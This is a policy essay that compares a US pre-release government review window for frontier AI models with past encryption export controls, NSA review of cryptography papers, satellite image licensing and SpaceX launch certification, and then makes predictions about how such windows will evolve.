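The maker of such a product, for example high-capacity network equipment, sends a classification request with technical details to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where the NSA has its headquarters, also reviews it. Under the bureau's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, the company may start exporting after 30 days unless the bureau has told it that the product does not qualify.

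A company may export if the bureau has not responded to its request within 30 days, a guarantee that Executive Order 14409 does not contain. But the bureau can put a request on hold, and days on hold do not count towards the 30. A company that applied on 4 January 2027 could normally export from 3 February. A 12-day hold would delay that to 15 February.

The encryption rule is milder than the AI window in other ways. The company can sell at home throughout the review, whereas the AI window delays release to American customers too. The company can also export most products immediately to customers in listed friendly countries, and it doesn't need a new review for a patch or an upgrade unless the encryption itself changes.

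The NSA's motives also differ between encryption and AI models. It gained from delaying or weakening encryption exports because good encryption makes its spying harder. With AI models, it gains mainly from early access, since a model that is good at hacking could help the agency.

#### From munitions to mass-market products

The government once treated nearly all encryption as a weapon. The table shows the main steps by which it relaxed the rules.

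| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| Before 1983 | The State Department licenses every export individually |
| 1992 | Quicker approval for software with keys of up to 40 bits |
| 1996 | Most commercial encryption moves to the Commerce Department, which lets companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promise to build in a way to recover keys |
| 1998 | Freer export of all products with keys of up to 56 bits |
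| January 2000 | Key length largely stops mattering; retail products need one 30-day review |
| July 2000 | Immediate export to the EU and several other allies |
| 2010 | Immediate export of most mass-market products after registration |
| 2021 | No notice needed for publishing ordinary open-source encryption code |

Much of this history comes from Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005). Both worked at Sun Microsystems, a computer company that stood to gain from looser rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) set out that year's change, which ended the 30-day wait for all but a few kinds of mass-market product.

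The 40-bit limit of 1992 was weak. In January 1996 a student used one $83,000 computer to break a 40-bit message in eight days, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 15 days. Each extra bit doubles the work, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken it about 2,700 years. The council, which advises the government on science, could find no analytical basis for choosing 40 bits and thought the limit was probably a political compromise. The 30 days in the June order also look like a political compromise with no analytical basis.

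Some of the rules were also hard to find. The State Department described the technical conditions for 40-bit exports in a newsletter and could change them without asking for public comment. It usually let American-controlled companies abroad buy stronger products, but this practice was unwritten, and sellers often could not find out in advance whether a customer qualified.

Companies responded by being too careful. Kerberos, a program that verifies users' identities, needed some encryption to do so. The rules exempted such products in principle, but most sites that distributed Kerberos removed all its encryption code anyway. An AI developer that doesn't know where the NSA's threshold lies might similarly remove skills that defenders need from a model.

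Vendors told the council that they avoided criticising the process in public because they were "effectively at the mercy of the export control regulators". The lack of public complaints about the AI window in the autumn of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that developers were happy with it.

#### Why the government gave way

Diffie and Landau give several reasons why the United States relaxed its export controls on encryption. The internet made businesses want encryption, and open-source programmers around the world could add it to software exported from the United States without it. The Pentagon also wanted to buy ordinary commercial products with good security, which companies would not build if they couldn't export them. In June 2000 the EU announced that it would end its controls on encryption trade with close partners, and the United States announced a similar change on 17 July.

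Congress also wanted to loosen the rules. In 1999 its bill had passed five House committees and was on its way to the floor when the administration announced that it would make similar changes itself. That concession let the administration keep the power to write the rules. The White House could use the same tactic with AI by publishing a more lenient framework just before Congress votes on a stricter law.

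A blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), gives the courts more of the credit. According to the post, the government eased the rules whenever a judge looked likely to strike them down.

Researchers had been counting foreign encryption products since 1993, seven years before the government loosened its export controls, which suggests that foreign competition was not enough by itself. The foreign products made the controls harder to defend, but Congress, the courts and the Pentagon's own needs probably determined the timing. Even then, government policy was to review products before sale, collect reports after export and still require licenses for sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001).

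### Lost sales and foreign substitutes

American export controls slowed the spread of encryption, at least until the mid-1990s. The National Research Council found that very few foreign companies sold general software with encryption built in, and that foreign products had not filled the gap left by American ones. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, so restricting them affected customers nearly everywhere. But the controls did not stop the major powers from using encryption, because they built their own systems.

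The controls also weakened security at home. American software companies made more than half their sales abroad and didn't want the expense of two versions, so they often sold the weak one to everybody.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 of them used strong encryption. An industry group that campaigned against the controls helped pay for the survey, and the product count doesn't measure sales.

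A better example of lost business is Brokat, a German company that sold internet banking software. It entered the market by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European market. Encryption brought in no more than 10% of its revenue, so American companies had lost sales of other products and services as well. An AI developer could lose business in the same way if a customer chose a Chinese model during a delay and then built its other systems around that model.

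Estimates of the total loss were much less reliable. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between about $35 billion and $95 billion over five years. That range was wide, and the government dropped most of the controls before the five years were up.

Customers also reacted to what they believed about American products. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that buyers could not measure the strength of encryption and sometimes chose a foreign product because its label looked better. Some foreign governments and sellers later told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. Foreign buyers of AI may have similar suspicions about a model that the NSA received a month before they did, and under a secret framework American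 companies have little evidence to offer in reply.

### Bernstein's lawsuit

In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence. He sued in February 1995, won in the district court, and won again on appeal in May 1999.

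Fletcher (1999), writing for two of the three appeal judges in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, held that source code is a form of expression because programmers read it to learn each other's ideas. The licensing rules were therefore a prior restraint. Such rules can survive only if they delay the speech for a short, fixed time, a court can review the decision quickly, and the government itself goes to court and proves its case.

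The encryption rules failed. They set a 90-day limit, but officials could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. Applicants who were refused could not go to court.

The AI window would also fare poorly under this standard if a court considered it compulsory and treated releasing a model as speech. The NSA has no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, developers cannot appeal the decision, and the order does not require the government to go to court.

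A court may well decide that a model is not speech. Fletcher contrasted source code, which people can read, with machine-readable code. Weights look more like machine-readable code, because nobody can read billions of them to learn an idea. Judge Thomas Nelson argued in dissent that even source code is mainly a tool for making a computer do something, and that argument is stronger for weights. *Bernstein* would help a researcher who wanted to publish a paper or training code more than it would help a company selling access to a model.

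The opinion also isn't binding law. The court withdrew it so that a larger panel could hear the case, and the government changed its rules before the hearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Another appeals court agreed in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were lawful.

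Bernstein continued his case against the new rules. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer promised that officials would not enforce several parts of them. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein 2003) reports that the judge relied on those promises to dismiss the case. After eight years, the courts had not settled whether the rules were constitutional. The government will probably use the same tactic if an AI developer's controls are challenged in court. In June 2026, Commerce lifted its controls on Anthropic's models a week after one of the company's customers sued.

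### The NSA's review of research papers

The government had also tried voluntary review of academic cryptography papers. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that presenting such papers at a conference might be a crime. The agency denied being behind the letter. The next year the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep an invention secret or face up to two years in prison. The office withdrew the order after protests.

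A study group of academics and the NSA's general counsel then looked for a compromise. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the resulting process. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they submitted it to a journal. The NSA could ask for changes or a delay, giving reasons where it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could also ignore the whole process.

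By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 cryptography papers and objected to two, and it resolved both cases with the authors. That record is better than critics might have expected. The scheme also had an appeal panel with a majority from outside the agency, which the AI pre-release window lacks. But the field had only a few dozen researchers and produced fewer than 100 papers a year, and the NSA knew the subject as well as anyone. Wallerstein doubted that the arrangement would suit other sciences.

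Davida was the only member of the group to vote against it. He feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one. The NSA worried instead that the system would miss a "blockbuster" paper because its author had not sent it in or because a journal had already seen it.

In 1989, Xerox submitted a paper to the NSA by Ralph Merkle, a cryptographer at the company who had designed two new encryption methods. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. But someone who had received the paper for review passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. The government did not punish anyone, and Merkle published the work in the normal way soon afterwards.

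The review never became compulsory, and it faded as the field grew and researchers began to share papers online. Xerox's decision fits critics' argument about the AI window, since a company with government contracts found a voluntary request hard to refuse. The leak has a more worrying parallel, because once someone copies an unreleased model's weights, an agreement between its developer and the NSA cannot recover them.

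### Licences for satellite images

An American company needs a licence to operate a satellite that takes pictures of the Earth. Under a 1992 law, the Commerce Department issues these licences through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The Defense and State departments advise on the licence conditions.

Until 2014, those conditions barred companies from selling most customers images sharper than 50 centimetres per pixel. When NOAA first licensed satellites that could take 50-centimetre images, in 2000, it made companies wait 24 hours before releasing their sharpest images, which gave each one a short pre-release window.

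The reviews were slow and hard to predict. Under rules from 2006, an applicant could wait 120 days or longer while agencies discussed its satellite, and it had no right to see the conditions in advance. NOAA acknowledged in *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) that this approach had stopped working. American licences could protect secrets only while American companies were almost the only sellers. By 2020 more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites. American companies could sell radar images no sharper than 50 centimetres, while some foreign rivals sold them at 24 centimetres, with about four times as much detail for the same area.

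#### The 2020 rule

In 2019 the government proposed to sort satellites by how much risk they posed. Companies objected that nearly every commercial satellite would count as high-risk. The final rule instead asks what customers can already buy, a change that The Space Review called a surprising turn in the industry's favour. It has three tiers:

- In Tier 1, customers can get substantially the same images from a source that NOAA does not license, such as a foreign company. The satellite faces almost no restrictions.
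- In Tier 2, only other American licensees sell such images. The government can order the company to stop collecting or selling some of them in a crisis.
- In Tier 3, nobody else sells such images. The Defense or State Department can ask for extra conditions, which last one year and can run to three. Only the secretary of one of those departments can request a longer extension.

NOAA also cut its application review time to 60 days. It can move a satellite to a lower tier when rivals catch up, and it published its criteria in *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021). The rule was still in force in August 2026, according to eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems*.

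The temporary conditions give the government time to protect itself, for example by hiding equipment that a new kind of sensor could detect. They expired roughly on schedule. In August 2023, three years after the rule took effect, Breaking Defense (2023) reported that NOAA had lifted conditions on Tier 3 satellites. The same month Umbra, an American radar company, showed an image at 16 centimetres, sharper than the foreign images that had embarrassed the regulators in 2020, so the old limits had clearly been holding American companies back.

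This kind of test depends on who decides what is available. A separate law bars American companies from selling satellite images of Israel sharper than those on sale elsewhere. NOAA kept the resolution limit at two metres until 2020, although a European company had been selling images at about half a metre since 2012.

#### Applying the test to AI

Suppose an American developer finishes a closed model that is about as good at hacking as a Chinese open-weight model. By NOAA's reasoning, the new model belongs in Tier 1, and the government should allow its release without a waiting period because an attacker could already download the Chinese model. If only other American closed models were as good, the new model would be in Tier 2. If it were better than all of them, it would be in Tier 3, which resembles the "state-of-the-art" definition in the August framework.

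The tier could change during a review. If testers received an American model on 20 January 2027 and a Chinese developer published the weights of an equally capable model on 1 February, the reason for holding the American model would largely disappear 12 days into the review.

Officials would need to compare models' hacking ability rather than their general ability, because open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Even then, the comparison would be harder than for satellites, where a single number describes much of a satellite's capability. One model might be better at finding flaws and another at using them to move through a network.

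Unfortunately, the test would also lead the United States to review its own models less as the models that foreign developers give away become more dangerous. That makes sense if the only aim is to keep a skill from attackers, since they could get it elsewhere. It makes less sense for safeguard testing, because a weak safeguard on a model with hundreds of millions of users can lead to harm even if a determined attacker has an alternative. A reasonable compromise would be to drop the wait for a Tier 1 model but continue testing it.

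NOAA also objected that waiting for foreign competitors to catch up would leave American industry "no better than tied for first place". This objection applies much less to AI, because the window only delays a model without limiting its abilities, whereas the satellite licences capped what a company could ever sell.

#### Paying for exclusive access

The government has sometimes bought exclusive access to products it might have tried to restrict. When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon's mapping agency paid Space Imaging about $1.9 million for a month's exclusive rights to its satellite images of the country. The company lost nothing, and the agency had to decide whether secrecy was worth the money.

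Doing this with a frontier model would cost far more. If a developer sells $40 billion a year and a new model would raise its sales by 5%, a month's delay costs it about $167 million in sales, nearly 17 times CAISI's annual budget. Congress is unlikely to pay that for every model. An unpaid delay could cost the company just as much, but the loss wouldn't appear in any budget.

### How SpaceX became a military launch supplier

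In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their rocket businesses into United Launch Alliance (ULA), which then launched nearly all of the Pentagon's large satellites. The Air Force cared most about reliability, because one failure could destroy a satellite worth more than a billion dollars. A new company had to get its rocket certified before it could win a contract for these launches.

Certifying SpaceX's Falcon 9 took nearly two years, from June 2013 to 26 May 2015. The Air Force checked the rocket against 125 criteria, studied three flights and carried out about 700 audits. It had about 150 people working on the process and spent more than $60 million, not counting what SpaceX spent.

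A misunderstanding took up some of that time. Larry Welch, a retired general who reviewed the process in 2015, found that Air Force staff thought they had to resolve every question about the design before certifying it, while SpaceX expected them to accept a rocket that was already flying. A developer and a government tester could easily have the same disagreement about a model.

In the meantime the Air Force had agreed to buy 36 rocket cores from ULA without competition. SpaceX sued in April 2014, arguing that it should have been able to bid for some of those launches. Under a settlement in January 2015, SpaceX dropped the case, and the Air Force promised to open more launches to competition and to work with the company to finish certification, which came four months later. The lawsuit probably helped, although SpaceX had already flown the required missions by then and had allies in Congress.

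Prices fell quickly:

| Date | Contract or offer | Price per launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | ULA's smallest Atlas V, in the Air Force's bulk purchase | About $164 million |
| April 2016 | SpaceX Falcon 9, for a GPS satellite | $82.7 million |
| December 2016 | ULA's list price for the smallest Atlas V | $109 million |
| March 2017 | SpaceX Falcon 9, for another GPS satellite | $96.5 million |

SpaceX's first price was about half what the Air Force had paid ULA, and ULA then cut its own price by a third. The comparison is rough because the launches differed and because it leaves out what the Air Force paid ULA separately to keep its launch sites and staff ready. Including those payments would make the saving larger.

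The low prices did not last for every mission. In April 2025 the Space Force gave SpaceX 28 launches for about $5.9 billion, an average of $211 million each, though many of these were heavier and more difficult. ULA got 19 launches and Blue Origin, a newer company, got seven, so SpaceX had gone from challenger to main supplier in ten years.

SpaceX could afford to wait for certification because NASA and commercial customers were already paying for its flights. The wait delayed only its military sales. A newcomer with a single AI model has no such income, so it may run out of money before it can break into the market.

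### Three predictions about pre-release windows

#### Controls loosen when foreign substitutes appear

The 2020 satellite rule is the best evidence that foreign competition leads governments to loosen controls, because NOAA gave that competition as its reason. The evidence from encryption is weaker. The government kept strict controls for seven years after researchers began listing foreign products, and it still reviews exports of tools for breaking into networks, the category most like a covered AI model. When foreign substitutes exist, the government seems to relax controls on ordinary commercial products first and on attack tools last.

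The prediction would be wrong if UK AISI found that a foreign open-weight model was as good at hacking as the American models under review, and a year later officials were still holding American models of that ability for the full 30 days. A year would be long enough for a fair test because the lead in AI changes so often. The existing exemption for open-weight models isn't evidence either way, because officials reportedly included it from the start.

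#### Informal reviews become routine

Encryption offers good evidence that an informal review can become a lasting rule. The 1992 agreement on 40-bit software began as a deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and one company. By 2000 the government's published rules included a standard 30-day review, and a version of it still applies. The review of cryptography papers, however, faded even though it had started smoothly.

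Exporters needed an answer before they could ship, whereas authors could publish without one. AI developers are in between. The order lets them release a model without the government's agreement, but the export controls of June 2026 showed that they might face restrictions if they do. The window will probably become routine as long as that threat is credible.

A leading developer could disprove this by releasing a covered model without offering it to the government first. If officials did nothing for six months and other developers then did the same, the window would be falling out of use, as the paper review did. Outsiders could be sure that the developer had skipped the window only if it said so.

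#### Certification protects the first supplier until a rival forces entry

ULA faced almost no competition for military launches for nine years and lowered its prices only after SpaceX entered the market. But ULA then replaced its old rockets with Vulcan, which also had to be certified. Certification took until March 2025, and the Space Force moved some GPS launches to SpaceX because Vulcan was late. Certification favours companies that already have an approved product, until they need approval for a new one.

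Frontier developers need approval for something new every few months, so incumbents should be less protected in AI than in rockets. Between models, they keep their experience with the testers and their place in the meetings where officials explain the rules. The prediction that incumbents will have an advantage would be wrong if a newcomer's first covered model got through the window within a week of the usual time for OpenAI and Anthropic, without a lawsuit or help from allies in Congress.
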